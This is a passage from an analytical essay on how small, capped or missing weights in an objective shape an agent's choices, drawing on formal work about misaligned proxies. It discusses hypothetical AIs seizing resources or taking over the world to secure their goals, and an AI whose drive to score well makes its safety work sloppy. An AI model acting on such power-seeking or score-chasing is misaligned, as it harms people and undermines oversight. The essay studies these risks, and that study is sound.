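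Forethought applies the same point to moral views on which the value of the whole universe has an upper limit. The universe is so large that Earth's descendants could change its total value only slightly, and a curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. On such a view, extra resources therefore add value almost as if there were no limit. The limit could instead apply to the difference humanity makes, but Forethought argues that this creates other problems, including violations of a basic principle for comparing risky options.

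### Values that an agent can satisfy

A value is *satiable* if there is some amount beyond which more adds nothing, and *insatiable* if more always adds something. Suppose each unit of B is worth w up to 100 units and nothing after that. If the value of A is linear and w is below 1, the agent makes no B, like the gardener with room for 50 flowers. But if the value of A is logarithmic and w is one millionth, the agent starts making B once it has a million units of the resource. By 1,000,100 units it has made all the B it wants, and it puts any further units into A.

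At vast scale, B's share is then close to zero, yet the agent has satisfied B completely. This matters for anything people need in a limited amount, such as enough sunlight for life on Earth. But it depends on A having diminishing returns. If A's returns are constant, B still needs a weight above the threshold, even if satisfying it would take only a tiny part of the agent's resources.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI with many goals will probably never have enough. People want only so much oxygen, but they want some other things without limit, and a combination of satiable and insatiable preferences is still insatiable. So even if an AI could satisfy most of its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant, a single goal that it couldn't fully satisfy would give it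 a use for all remaining resources.

The arithmetic supports this, because if A is worth nothing beyond some amount, the agent spends all its remaining resources on B, however low B's weight. But by the same reasoning, a value that people welcome would get nearly everything if it were the insatiable one, so the arithmetic doesn't show that an AI's insatiable goal would be bad for people.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that a goal which looks satiable may not be. An AI that wanted only to paint one car red could keep using energy to make sure the car was red and to build defences against anyone ever painting it blue.

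This kind of insatiability is real but weak, because returns to extra certainty can diminish very fast. Suppose the value of the red car is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the number of units used on checking, so that each further unit cuts the remaining doubt by about 63 per cent. Suppose the AI also values B linearly, at one millionth of a point per unit. It stops checking after about 13.8 units, when the marginal value of checking, e^(−x), has fallen to one millionth, and uses the rest on B. If doubt falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/x, it stops at 1,000 units. Either way, checking takes a negligible part of 10¹⁵ units. The AI would use everything on certainty only if no other value had returns that diminished more slowly.

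### How the hungriest value affects incentives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has remarked that the most resource-hungry component of an AI's values would eventually dominate its use of resources. This fits the cases above, where the good whose returns diminish most slowly ends up with nearly all the resources. Carlsmith adds that we need a further assumption to conclude that an AI has any resource-hungry component. The familiar example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible includes that assumption, because such an AI values each paperclip as much as the last.

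A component of an agent's values can dominate how it spends resources without giving it much reason to take risks to get them. Carlsmith's example is an AI that gets 99 per cent of its available utility from a very small amount of resources and needs the galaxies only for the last 1 per cent. Suppose it can either have the 99 per cent for certain or try to seize everything, which would give it 100 per cent if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 99 per cent. For an AI that gets 1 per cent from the small amount and 99 per cent from the galaxies, any chance above 1 per cent is enough. Yet either AI, if given the galaxies, would spend nearly all of them on the same thing.

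In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) discusses a similar example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI tasked with making at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can check and recheck that the paperclip exists. This makes sense only if taking over has almost no downside. The attempt would look much less attractive if it carried even a 1 per cent chance that someone would shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip.

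Getting more resources can also use up something else that the agent values. Carlsmith imagines someone who cares about spending the next week with their family and about making one paperclip. Taking over the world would make the paperclip's existence more certain, but it would mean a month away from home. That person could easily prefer to stay, make the paperclip and accept a little doubt about whether it exists. Carlsmith notes that a powerful enough agent might manage both the takeover and the week with family.

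Developers might be able to use satiable values on purpose. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that developers should consider satisfying an AI's unintended preferences when this takes few resources. Its conditions include that the AI hasn't been caught behaving dangerously, and that satisfying the preferences wouldn't make the AI much less useful or more ambitious in its misalignment. The post's central case is an AI that mostly wants to help but whose drive to score well makes its safety work sloppy.

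If that drive can be satisfied, the case is like the greenhouse with enough tomatoes. Once the AI has the scores it wants, its wish to help determines what it does next, even if that wish has a lower weight. If the drive can't be satisfied, developers could keep giving the AI high scores without changing its priorities.

The target of the insatiable value matters just as much. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term values leads to a nearly worthless future, but he makes an exception for values that put "non-trivial weight" on something exactly right. No single number marks where a weight becomes non-trivial. With 10¹⁵ units to divide, y gets nearly everything under ln x + wy when w is one millionth, but nothing under x + wy even when w is 0.99. If the lightly weighted value is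 slightly wrong, giving it nearly all the resources may not help.

### Ceilings and weights in moral views

Some moral views cap the total value of good things but not the total badness of bad things. Suppose good things together can be worth at most 1 point, each bad unit subtracts a millionth of a point, and one unit in every million is bad. A world of a billion units has 1,000 bad ones, which subtract only a thousandth of a point. A world of 10¹⁵ units has a billion bad ones, which subtract 1,000 points, more than any amount of good can offset.

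Forethought finds that views which add up goods and bads separately in this way imply that eliminating bads matters much more than adding goods. As a civilisation grows, the good approaches its ceiling while the bad keeps accumulating. Applying one ceiling to the difference between good and bad avoids this problem, but then a tiny shift in the balance between huge amounts of good and bad could turn a future from worthless into nearly ideal.

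All these results assume that the weight per unit stays the same as scale grows. If weights are set by range instead, the effect of scale can disappear. Take the score ln x + wy, and suppose its designer makes the largest amount of B the agent could produce always worth c points. The weight per unit is then c/R, which falls as resources grow. If c is above 1, the agent spends R/c on A and the rest on B. When c is 2, each good gets half, whether R is 1,000 or 10¹⁵. If c is 1 or less, B gets nothing at any scale, even though its returns never diminish.

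This is the same dependence on range that misled the students with the cars. Forethought considers it when asking how someone unsure between moral views should weigh them. One method scales each view so that extinction counts as 0 and the best achievable future as 1. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this method would have had to cut the weight on a view that puts no ceiling on value to less than a billionth of what it was, even for choices whose effects had not changed in size. Forethought calls this absurd and prefers methods that don't tie the weights to the best and worst achievable futures.

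## What still separates a tiny weight from no weight

A tiny weight on B still differs from a weight of zero when gaining B requires giving up no A, and when giving up a little A yields an enormous amount of B. The gardener who counts a flower at a tenth of a point and the neighbour who counts it at nothing plant identical greenhouses. But if each also has a wall where 40 flowers can grow and tomatoes can't, the gardener plants the flowers, while the neighbour has no reason to plant them or not to, and may leave the wall bare. The gardener would also give up one kilogram of tomatoes for a million flowers, which the neighbour would refuse to do.

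### Ties

Suppose the gardener must choose one of four plans.

| Plan | Tomatoes (kg) | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes inside, bare wall | 500 | 0 |
| Tomatoes inside, flowers on the wall | 500 | 40 |
| One square metre of flowers inside, flowers on the wall | 495 | 60 |
| Flowers everywhere | 0 | 2,040 |

If a flower counts for anything at all, planting the wall beats leaving it bare. Growing only tomatoes inside is best as long as a flower counts for less than a quarter of a point. A gardener who gives flowers a weight of one billionth therefore makes the same choice as one who gives them a weight of a fifth. The bare wall ties with the planted one only when the weight is exactly zero.

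On any finite list of options, a small enough positive weight on B selects the option with the most A and uses B only to break ties. Let a* be the most A that any option offers, and b* the most B among the options that offer a*. Let g be the gap between a* and the next-highest amount of A, and D the amount by which the largest B on the list exceeds b*. At any positive weight w, an option with a* of A but less than b* of B scores below (a*, b*). Compared with (a*, b*), an option with less A loses at least g points and gains at most wD, so (a*, b*) is best whenever w is below g/D. In the greenhouse, g is 5 and D is 2,000, which guarantees this result for any weight below 0.0025, although the actual limit is 0.25.

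With infinitely many options, the choice may only approach (a*, b*). Let (a, b) be the best option at weight w. It scores at least as well as (a*, b*), and no option has more A than a*, so

0 ≤ a* − a ≤ w(b − b*)

This means that b is never below b* and, if the attainable amount of B is limited, that a approaches a* as w falls to zero. If the attainable amounts form a closed and bounded set, the choice then approaches an attainable option with a* of A and at least b* of B. By definition, no option with a* of A has more than b* of B, so the limit is (a*, b*).

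Friedlander and Tseng (2006), in *Exact Regularization of Convex Programs*, prove a general version for problems where lower scores are better. When the main goal and the constraints are linear, the choice is always exact below some positive weight. With curved constraints, there may be no such weight. In one of their examples, the best value of the main goal is zero, and adding a secondary goal with a weight of 0.01 raises it to about 0.000025. The quarter-circle frontier also has no positive weight below which the choice is exact.

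In the limit, the agent first makes as much A as it can and uses B only to choose between options that tie on A. Under this *lexical priority* for A, no amount of B outweighs any loss of A. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter matters only for ordering words with the same first letter.

People who schedule deliveries and repairs sometimes choose weights to produce this ordering. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) multiplies the main goal by a constant just large enough to enforce the ordering. *Dynamic Demand Management for Parcel Lockers* (2024) instead divides the secondary goal by a number larger than its highest attainable total. The secondary goal then always contributes less than 1, so it can't make up for losing even one unit of the main goal, which is measured in whole units.

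According to the same paper, very small weights can cause numerical problems. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a computer that adds 1 to a score of 10¹⁷ gets 10¹⁷ again. If B contributes that 1, rounding makes the tiny weight act like a zero weight, even in a tie.

A tiny weight can remain a mere tie-breaker even as resources grow. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) proves that, in linear problems, a large enough ratio between the weights reproduces lexical priority whatever the resource totals. The ratio needed depends on the rates at which resources turn into goods, so new technology can change it. The result doesn't cover diminishing returns to A, which can turn B from a near tie-breaker into the main use of resources as resources grow.

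### How often a tie-breaker matters

Exact ties are rare if every resource has another use. If tomatoes could grow on the wall, even badly, planting flowers there would mean growing fewer tomatoes. Exact ties still occur when the agent has all the A it can use, when A comes in whole units and some resources are left over, or when a resource is useless for A.

Amador Hidalgo and Romero (1989), in *Redundancy in lexicographic goal programming*, examined 20 published models that rank goals lexically and found that almost 26 per cent of the priority levels had no effect. The other levels did have an effect, but goals in such models typically have targets, such as an income of at least $10,000, and lower goals come into play once a plan meets the target. Lower goals would probably matter less if the higher goal were to make as much A as possible.

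Near ties are more common than exact ties, and a tiny weight affects those too. Suppose an agent compares factory designs that each produce a random amount of A between 0 and 1,000 units and, independently, a random amount of B between 0 and 100. With a weight of one millionth on B, the agent gives up at most 0.0001 units of A for the largest possible gain in B. Among 1,000 designs, the top two for A typically differ by about one unit, so the weight almost never matters. Among a billion designs, about a hundred come within 0.0001 units of the highest output of A. The agent then gets about 94 units of B on average, compared with 50 for an agent that ignores B.

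A wider search can therefore help a lightly weighted value, as long as that value doesn't compete with A. The tie-breaker works best for values that take almost no resources to satisfy. The colour of the factory's walls may not compete with A, but a forest on the site is more likely to, because the land could hold more machines.

### Enormous offers

An agent that gives B a constant weight w will give up one unit of A for more than 1/w units of B. If w is one millionth, the threshold is a million units, and if w is 10⁻³⁰, it is 10³⁰ units. An agent that gives B zero weight refuses every such offer, and so does an agent that gives A lexical priority.

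Philosophers call the willingness to trade at some quantity the *Archimedean property*. B has this property relative to A if, for any amount of A, some amount of B is at least as good. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) give the example of someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen, but would choose Copenhagen if the stay there were long enough.

Some philosophers deny that all goods have this property. James Griffin suggested that fifty years at a very high level of well-being outrank any number of years barely worth living. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this *weak superiority*, meaning that some amount of A is better than any amount of B. Under *strong superiority*, any amount of A, however small, is better than any amount of B. Griffin called these "discontinuity" and "trumping", respectively.

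A good can be superior without having infinite value. Suppose A comes in whole units worth 1 point each, and any amount of B is worth less than c points. If c is 1, a single unit of A is better than any amount of B. If c is 3, one unit isn't enough, but three are.

The philosopher Jonathan Riley has argued that enough of a lower pleasure would outweigh a higher pleasure of finite value. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that this assumes value is additive. If each further unit of the lower pleasure adds less than the one before, the total may never reach the value of the higher pleasure. Riley's argument does work for a weighted sum with constant returns, where enough of a value with any positive weight, however small, outweighs a fixed amount of the others.

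An agent may therefore refuse an enormous offer of B even though its weight on B is positive. Suppose y units of B are worth w ln(1 + y), which has no upper limit, and w is one millionth. Making up for the loss of one unit of A would take a number of units of B with more than 434,000 digits, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the same agent would give up a ten-millionth of a unit of A for a single unit of B. Reducing the amount of A the agent must give up is therefore a more reliable test of whether its weight on B is zero than increasing the amount of B on offer.

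An agent that maximizes an ordinary numerical score can imitate lexical priority over a limited set of options, but not over all continuous amounts. *Identifying and analysing dominant preferences in discrete choice experiments* notes that no utility function can represent a lexicographic ordering, which is true when the goods vary continuously. *Linear lexicographic optimization and preferential bidding system* (2022) describes a method that gets around this with "infinitesimal" weights, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

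### Which choices reveal a tiny weight

The table compares four agents that start with no B. Two of them put a weight of one millionth on B. One of these values every unit of B equally. The other values all possible B at no more than a millionth of a point in total, and nearly all of that comes from the first thousand units.

| Offer | Constant value | Capped value | Lexical priority for A | Zero weight |
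|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 B for nothing | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Indifferent |
| 1,000 B for 1 A | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| 2 million B for 1 A | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| 2 million B for 0.0000001 A | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |

The moderate-stakes offer, 1,000 units of B for one unit of A, is the least useful for distinguishing the agents. All four refuse it, which shows only that none of them values 1,000 units of B more than one unit of A.

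Free gifts distinguish a zero weight from a positive one, but they don't measure how large a positive weight is. A tester also needs to repeat them, because an indifferent agent may take B by chance or habit. Hess, Rose and Polak (2010), in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, mention survey respondents who always pick the same option, often the first one they read. The tester should therefore vary the order of the options.

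Noise makes the test even harder. Suppose an agent chooses somewhat randomly, following the logit model, in which the odds of choosing an option rise smoothly with its score. If two options tie on A and one has 1,000 more units of B, an agent with a weight of one millionth on B chooses the option with more B about 50.025 per cent of the time. A tester would need about 16 million choices for the excess over 50 per cent to be twice the typical random error.

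Transport researchers meet the same problem when they ask people to choose between a slow free road and a fast toll road. Suppose a driver refuses to pay $5, $10 or $20 to save half an hour. The driver values an hour at less than $10, but the figure could be $9, a cent or nothing. As Hess, Rose and Polak point out, someone who always takes the cheapest option reveals only an upper limit on the value they place on time. Larger incentives might reveal more, but they can make the survey unrealistic.

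Better offers can help a great deal in telling a tiny weight from no weight. Cairns and van der Pol (2004), in *Repeated follow-up as a method for reducing non-trading behaviour*, asked 203 university students about the timing and duration of future health states, and adjusted each new choice to the previous answer. Only one student never traded timing against duration. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that many people who seem to have lexical priorities haven't been given an offer that would make them trade.

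Statistical models can also misclassify a low weight as zero. Researchers often sort respondents into those who consider an attribute and those who ignore it, and fix the attribute's weight at zero for the second group. One such study implied that 90 per cent of respondents ignored cost. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argue that the zero group also includes people with low weights. When they allowed for more variation in weights, the estimated share of people who ignored an attribute fell substantially in three data sets, in some cases to zero. They add that the opposite error is possible, because a group with a low estimated weight may include people whose weight is zero.

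The difference matters for predictions outside the survey. Someone with a small weight on cost will pay a lot for a faster journey, while a weight of exactly zero implies they would pay any amount.

### Two definitions of omission

In the usual sense, an objective omits B if it doesn't depend on B at all, so an objective that gives B a weight of 10⁻³⁰ doesn't omit it, however little B results. An objective *effectively omits* B within a stated set of options if setting B's weight to zero would leave exactly the same options best.

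Effective omission depends on what the agent can do. The gardener who gives flowers a weight of a tenth effectively omits them when the only options are ways of planting a sunny greenhouse. If a tree shades part of the greenhouse, or a bare wall becomes available, the gardener no longer omits flowers, even though their tastes haven't changed.

The usual definition has the advantage of staying fixed when circumstances change. A designer who writes an objective by hand can check whether B appears in it. But this check is a poor guide to results, since it puts a weight of 10⁻³⁰ in the same category as the correct weight. It is also hard to apply to an agent whose objective nobody can read.

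Effective omission is closer to what people can observe, but it doesn't show how much an agent cares about B. A devoted florist effectively omits flowers in a greenhouse where none can grow. Effective omission also doesn't always mean a bad outcome for B. An employer who cares only about output may keep an office comfortable because people work better there, and giving comfort a small weight of its own might change nothing.

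A claim that an agent effectively omits a value has to specify which options it covers. If the agent ignores B in every choice a tester offers, the tester has learned only about those choices, and a positive weight on B may still matter in new ones. If the weight is zero, the agent may still choose new options that happen to produce B, but never because it wants B.

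## Formal models of missing and misweighted values

An objective that omits a value can lead to the same choice as one that gives it too little weight, but that doesn't tell us how much people lose. Several researchers have built models to find out. Most of this work starts from the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020), which deals only with omission.

### Objectives that leave a value out

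The model represents the world as a list of *attributes*, such as the diversity of the videos on a website, and people always prefer more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible. Every attribute uses scarce resources, so at that limit, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lower bound. People delegate to an AI agent but can describe only some of the attributes to it, so its proxy for their preferences depends on those alone. The agent changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

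Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. Suppose an omitted attribute k were above its lower bound. The agent could lower k slightly, which would free some of the scarce resource, and use it to raise an attribute j that the proxy counts. The new state would have a higher proxy score because the proxy includes j but not k. But the final state was supposed to have the highest score, so k can't have been above its lower bound.

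The proof assumes that every attribute competes for something scarce. It doesn't apply to flowers on a wall where tomatoes can't grow, or to office workers' comfort if the employer's output depends on it.

If exchange rates are constant, an agent that gives k a positive weight below the threshold also drives k to its lower bound.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. If each attribute has a lower bound of zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20.

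Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18. The total may rise for a while, since the best state lies between this starting point and the agent's final state. But the agent ends with about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, true value also rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly, and every pair of attributes the designers might have chosen eventually leads to a loss.

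The paper doesn't cover proxies that include all four attributes at the wrong weights, but we can calculate their effects using the same constraint. In the table, revenue and engagement have their correct weight of 1, and the weight on the other two varies.

| Weight on diversity and well-being | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
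| 0.5 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 18.97 |
| 0.1 | 7.04 | 0.70 | 15.48 |
| 0.01 | 7.07 | 0.07 | 14.28 |
| 0 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 |

Giving a value half its correct weight lowers the total by about 5 per cent from the best possible, and omitting the value lowers it by 29 per cent. Giving the value a hundredth of its correct weight recovers less than 3 per cent of the loss from omitting it.

### When omission can do unlimited harm

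A loss of 29 per cent is moderate, but the main theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concerns when the loss can be arbitrarily large. Its condition, *compactness*, applies to the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least a given amount, ignoring the lower bounds. For every such amount, the set must be closed, meaning that it includes its own edges, and bounded, meaning that it doesn't go on forever. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worth less than the given amount.

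The theorem states that compactness holds exactly when optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute can do unlimited harm. That is, for any omitted attribute and any level of value, however low, optimization ends at or below that level if the attribute's lower bound is low enough.

Neth's earlier example, where true value is happiness (x) plus beauty (y) and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20, satisfies compactness. When beauty couldn't fall below zero, an agent that ignored it reached a total of 4.25. If beauty can instead fall to −1,000, with negative values representing ugliness, the same agent lowers it to −1,000. This adds less than 0.08 to happiness and brings the total to about −996.

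The next table shows how a misweighted proxy would do in both cases, with happiness at its correct weight of 1.

| Weight on beauty | Beauty, if it can't fall below 0 | Total | Beauty, if it can fall to −1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 1/2 | 2.74 | 6.47 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 1/30 | 0 | 4.25 | −0.63 | 3.64 |
| One millionth | 0 | 4.25 | −15.6 | −11.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.25 | −1,000 | −996 |

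When beauty can't fall below zero, a weight of one millionth is as bad as none. When beauty can fall to −1,000, an agent that gives it no weight lowers it all the way to that bound, while an agent with the tiny weight stops at −15.6, because each further unit of beauty given up adds only half as much happiness as the one before. Lowering the bound to −1,000,000 would make the outcome far worse under omission but wouldn't change it under the tiny weight. The theorem's unlimited harm therefore comes from omission, and we can't assume that a misweighted proxy would also cause unlimited harm.

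Compactness fails in some simple cases with constant exchange rates. In another of Neth's examples, x + y can't exceed 5, true value is x + 2y, and the proxy counts only y. The agent reduces x as far as it can, but each unit of x it gives up yields a unit of y, which is worth twice as much. Maximizing the proxy therefore gives people the best possible result, even though the proxy omits x, which they value.

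Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the true value that a little more of it adds, divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses up. Under some technical assumptions, compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls toward zero as the attribute grows, which can happen because returns diminish or opportunity costs rise.

### Protecting what the proxy omits

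One remedy is to make the agent leave every omitted attribute as it was. If the recommendation system has to keep diversity and well-being at 6, it can still raise revenue and engagement from 3 to 3.74 each, which increases the total from 18 to about 19.5. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true value. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to keep an agent from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

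People could also keep updating the proxy. Without further assumptions, this guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the agent destroys a large amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. The only safe choice is then to switch the agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent wastes nothing, so it lowers omitted attributes only to get more of those in the proxy.

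Under this assumption, people can make steady progress by always choosing a proxy that includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity, and revising it before the world has changed much. In the recommendation example, the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. Revenue and engagement start at 3, half as high as diversity and well-being, so a small increase in them does twice as much good per unit of the constraint used. The designers' proxy is therefore sensible at the start and becomes bad only if they keep it too long.

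The method can stall short of the best state when too many attributes are equally sensitive for the proxy to include them all. Combining the two remedies solves this. The world converges to the best possible state if the proxy includes only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute, the agent holds everything else fixed, and people keep updating the pair. This requires that returns never increase and opportunity costs never fall.

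Neth objects that people would need to measure every attribute and its effect on true value. If they could, they would hardly need a proxy. They would also need an agent that lets them change its objective. Still, the result fits the boat example, where no fixed weight on water could produce the right cargo. A loader could produce it by repeatedly raising the weight of whichever good was scarcer.

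### Neth's objections to compactness

Neth accepts that optimizing a proxy drives omitted attributes to their lower bounds, but argues that compactness is the wrong test for when this is bad.

One problem is that harm may depend on lower bounds that don't exist. If the world starts with 2 each of happiness and beauty, an agent that counts only happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25. People are better off even though compactness holds, because beauty can't fall below zero. If the world starts with 3 of each, the same agent reduces the total from 6 to 4.25.

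Compactness also excludes any true value function with a lower bound. For example, if no state is worth less than zero, then the set of states worth at least zero includes every state that satisfies the constraint, and that set is unbounded when the attributes have no lower bounds. If we put x + y through an S-shaped curve that keeps it between 0 and 1, the ranking of states and the damage from ignoring beauty stay the same, but compactness fails.

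Neth proposes two other conditions.

*Minimal Balance* requires at least one omitted feature to be above its lower bound whenever true value is at its highest. The agent drives every omitted feature to its lower bound, so under this condition it can't reach the best state. The happiness example satisfies the condition because its best state includes 3.32 of beauty.

*Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature starts above its lower bound, and that every possible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. When both hold, the agent eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start. The happiness example meets these requirements if the world starts with 3 of each, but not if it starts with 2 of each. The recommendation system that starts with a total of 18 also meets them, because the best total without any well-being is about 17.3.

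These conditions require much less information about values than compactness does. To check Minimal Balance, people only need to know which states are best, and to check Actual Balance, they only need a ranking of the states. They don't have to say how much better one state is than another.

Neth also distinguishes between measuring the loss against the best state and measuring it against the starting state. Ignoring beauty leads to a state worth 2.40 less than the best one, so it would be worth giving up as much as 2.40 in value to find and use the true value function. That state is worth 1.75 less than a start at 3 of each, but 0.25 more than a start at 2 of each.

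These results describe where the agent ends up but not how quickly it gets there. Something outside the model, such as other agents or natural disasters, could also stop it from reaching the end point.

### Kinds of proxy

Neth calls a proxy that depends on only some of the relevant features a *subset proxy*. Neth does not analyze proxies that include every feature but weight them wrongly. The two balance conditions still apply whenever optimizing such a proxy drives a feature to its lower bound, as happens to beauty when its weight is one thirtieth.

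A proxy can also track something people don't value but that usually correlates with what they do value. A university department might count publications because productive researchers tend to do good work. The proof about omitted attributes covers this case too, because it requires only that the proxy rises with whatever it counts. If quality and quantity compete for researchers' time, a department that pursues quantity hard enough drives quality to its minimum, and the correlation that justified the proxy disappears.

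### Objectives that include every value

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study an agent that cares about everything people care about. In their model, true value is a continuous function of a list of attributes and rises with each of them. The agent's objective, which they call a *tradeoff proxy*, is also continuous and rises with each attribute, but may imply different trade-offs between them.

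A chosen level of human value, η, defines a bad result. A proxy is η-catastrophic if expected human value ends at or below η as the agent's power to optimize grows without limit, whatever the starting point and whatever optimization method the agent uses.

If the possible combinations of attributes have limits, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy provably exists exactly when some point on the Pareto frontier is worth η or less to people. The need for such a point is easy to show. An agent that wants more of every attribute ends on the frontier, because anywhere else it could get more of one without losing any of another. If every point on the frontier is worth more than η, the agent can't end at or below η.

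Conversely, for any point on the frontier, however bad it is for people, some objective increases with every attribute and still ranks that point above all other possible ones. The proof constructs a surface that touches the set of possible states only at the chosen point, then defines an objective that has the same value everywhere on that surface.

Cross and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI agent that runs a restaurant's kitchen on a fixed budget. Its training has made it care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients raise satisfaction but leave money for fewer meals. Every point on the frontier is best for some tradeoff proxy, including the point where the restaurant serves as many meals as it can and nobody is satisfied.

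For illustration, suppose that meals and satisfaction can each reach 100, and that their squares can add up to at most 10,000. If people value a meal and a point of satisfaction equally, the best result is about 71 of each, totalling 141. The worst points on the frontier have 100 of one and none of the other, so a tradeoff proxy can bring the total down to 100, but no lower. If people value a point of satisfaction as much as ten meals, the best total is about 1,005, while 100 meals with no satisfaction are worth only 100. The agent can then lose about 90 per cent of the possible value even though its proxy gives weight to both attributes.

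But what kind of objective would do this? A weighted sum can't, because on this curved frontier any positive weight on satisfaction yields some satisfaction. An objective that works is

meals + satisfaction³ ÷ 100,000

An agent with this objective always prefers more satisfaction. It values 10 points of satisfaction at only a hundredth of a meal, but getting them means serving half a meal less. It values all 100 points at 10 meals, but getting them means serving no meals. So it serves 100 meals and ignores satisfaction. The objective includes everything people want, but its returns to satisfaction increase steeply, which is a much stranger fault than a slightly low weight.

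The theorem therefore allows for much more than small errors. It also shows only that harmful proxies exist, and Cross and colleagues point out that it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require an assumption about which objectives training tends to produce. There is evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, so the choice of language could make the probability of catastrophe almost anything.

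Caring about every attribute does offer some protection, because the agent wastes nothing. In the restaurant, it would never serve 50 meals with no satisfaction when it could serve 100. A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst possible state only if the frontier contains a point such that no other possible state is worse in some respect and better in none. Cross and colleagues consider this possible but unnatural.

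### How much a wrong weight can cost

To reason about small errors, we need a measure of error that limits the loss, and the share of cases in which an agent is wrong doesn't. Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two railway switches, which have four settings between them. The agent values three of the settings exactly as people do, at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The fourth makes two trains crash. People value it at 0 and the agent values it at 1, so the agent causes the crash.

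*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) explains why a single error can matter so much. An agent that underrates a good option may still pick another good one, but an agent that greatly overrates even one bad option is likely to pick it. The paper proves a general limit on the loss that depends on the largest overestimate of any option.

Wrong weights produce a more regular kind of error, because they misjudge each option in proportion to how much of the misweighted value it contains. This makes it possible to derive a simple limit. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the right weights, and w₁, w₂ and so on the agent's. Let s be the best option under the right weights and t the option the agent chooses, with sᵢ and tᵢ as the amounts of value i in each. The loss is

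Σ vᵢ(sᵢ − tᵢ)

where Σ means adding up over all the values. The agent chose t, so s can't score higher under its own weights, and

Σ wᵢ(sᵢ − tᵢ) ≤ 0

Subtracting the second sum from the first can't make it smaller, so

loss ≤ Σ (vᵢ − wᵢ)(sᵢ − tᵢ) ≤ Σ |vᵢ − wᵢ| × |sᵢ − tᵢ|

The loss is therefore at most the error in each weight times the difference in that value between the two options, added up over all the values. This bound holds for a frontier of any shape. It also holds with diminishing returns, as long as the agent is wrong only about the weights. In that case, sᵢ and tᵢ stand for the value of each amount instead of the amount itself.

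Multiplying all of an agent's weights by the same number changes the limit but not the agent's choices, so we first have to put both sets of weights on the same scale. In the cases below, the weight on the other good is 1 in both sets. The straight-line and quarter-circle cases use the frontiers from earlier, with 1,000 units of the resource, a right weight of 1.05 and an agent's weight of 0.95.

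| Case | Error in weight | Difference in amount | Limit on loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Quarter circle | 0.1 | 35 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Beauty at half its weight | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Beauty omitted (can't fall below 0) | 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 2.40 |

The error in the weight is the same in the first two rows, but the loss is almost 30 times as large in the first. On the straight line, the agent jumps from one corner solution to the other, so the amount of the good changes by the full amount available. The limit can also be very close to the actual loss. If the agent's weight were 0.9999 instead of 0.95, the loss would still be 50 and the limit would be 50.1.

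### Why wide ranges make small errors costly

People usually can't know which option an agent will choose, but they may know the range of each value, from the lowest possible amount to the highest. Using the range in place of the difference gives a looser limit that doesn't depend on the agent's choice. If only one weight is wrong and its value can vary by 1,000 units, an error below 0.001 guarantees a loss of less than 1 point. If the value can vary by a billion units, the error must be below a billionth to guarantee the same.

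The mathematical reason for setting weights by swings is that a swing weight already includes the range, so an error in it directly gives the points that people could lose. An error in a weight per unit looks equally small whether the range is ten units or ten billion, even though its effect grows with the range.

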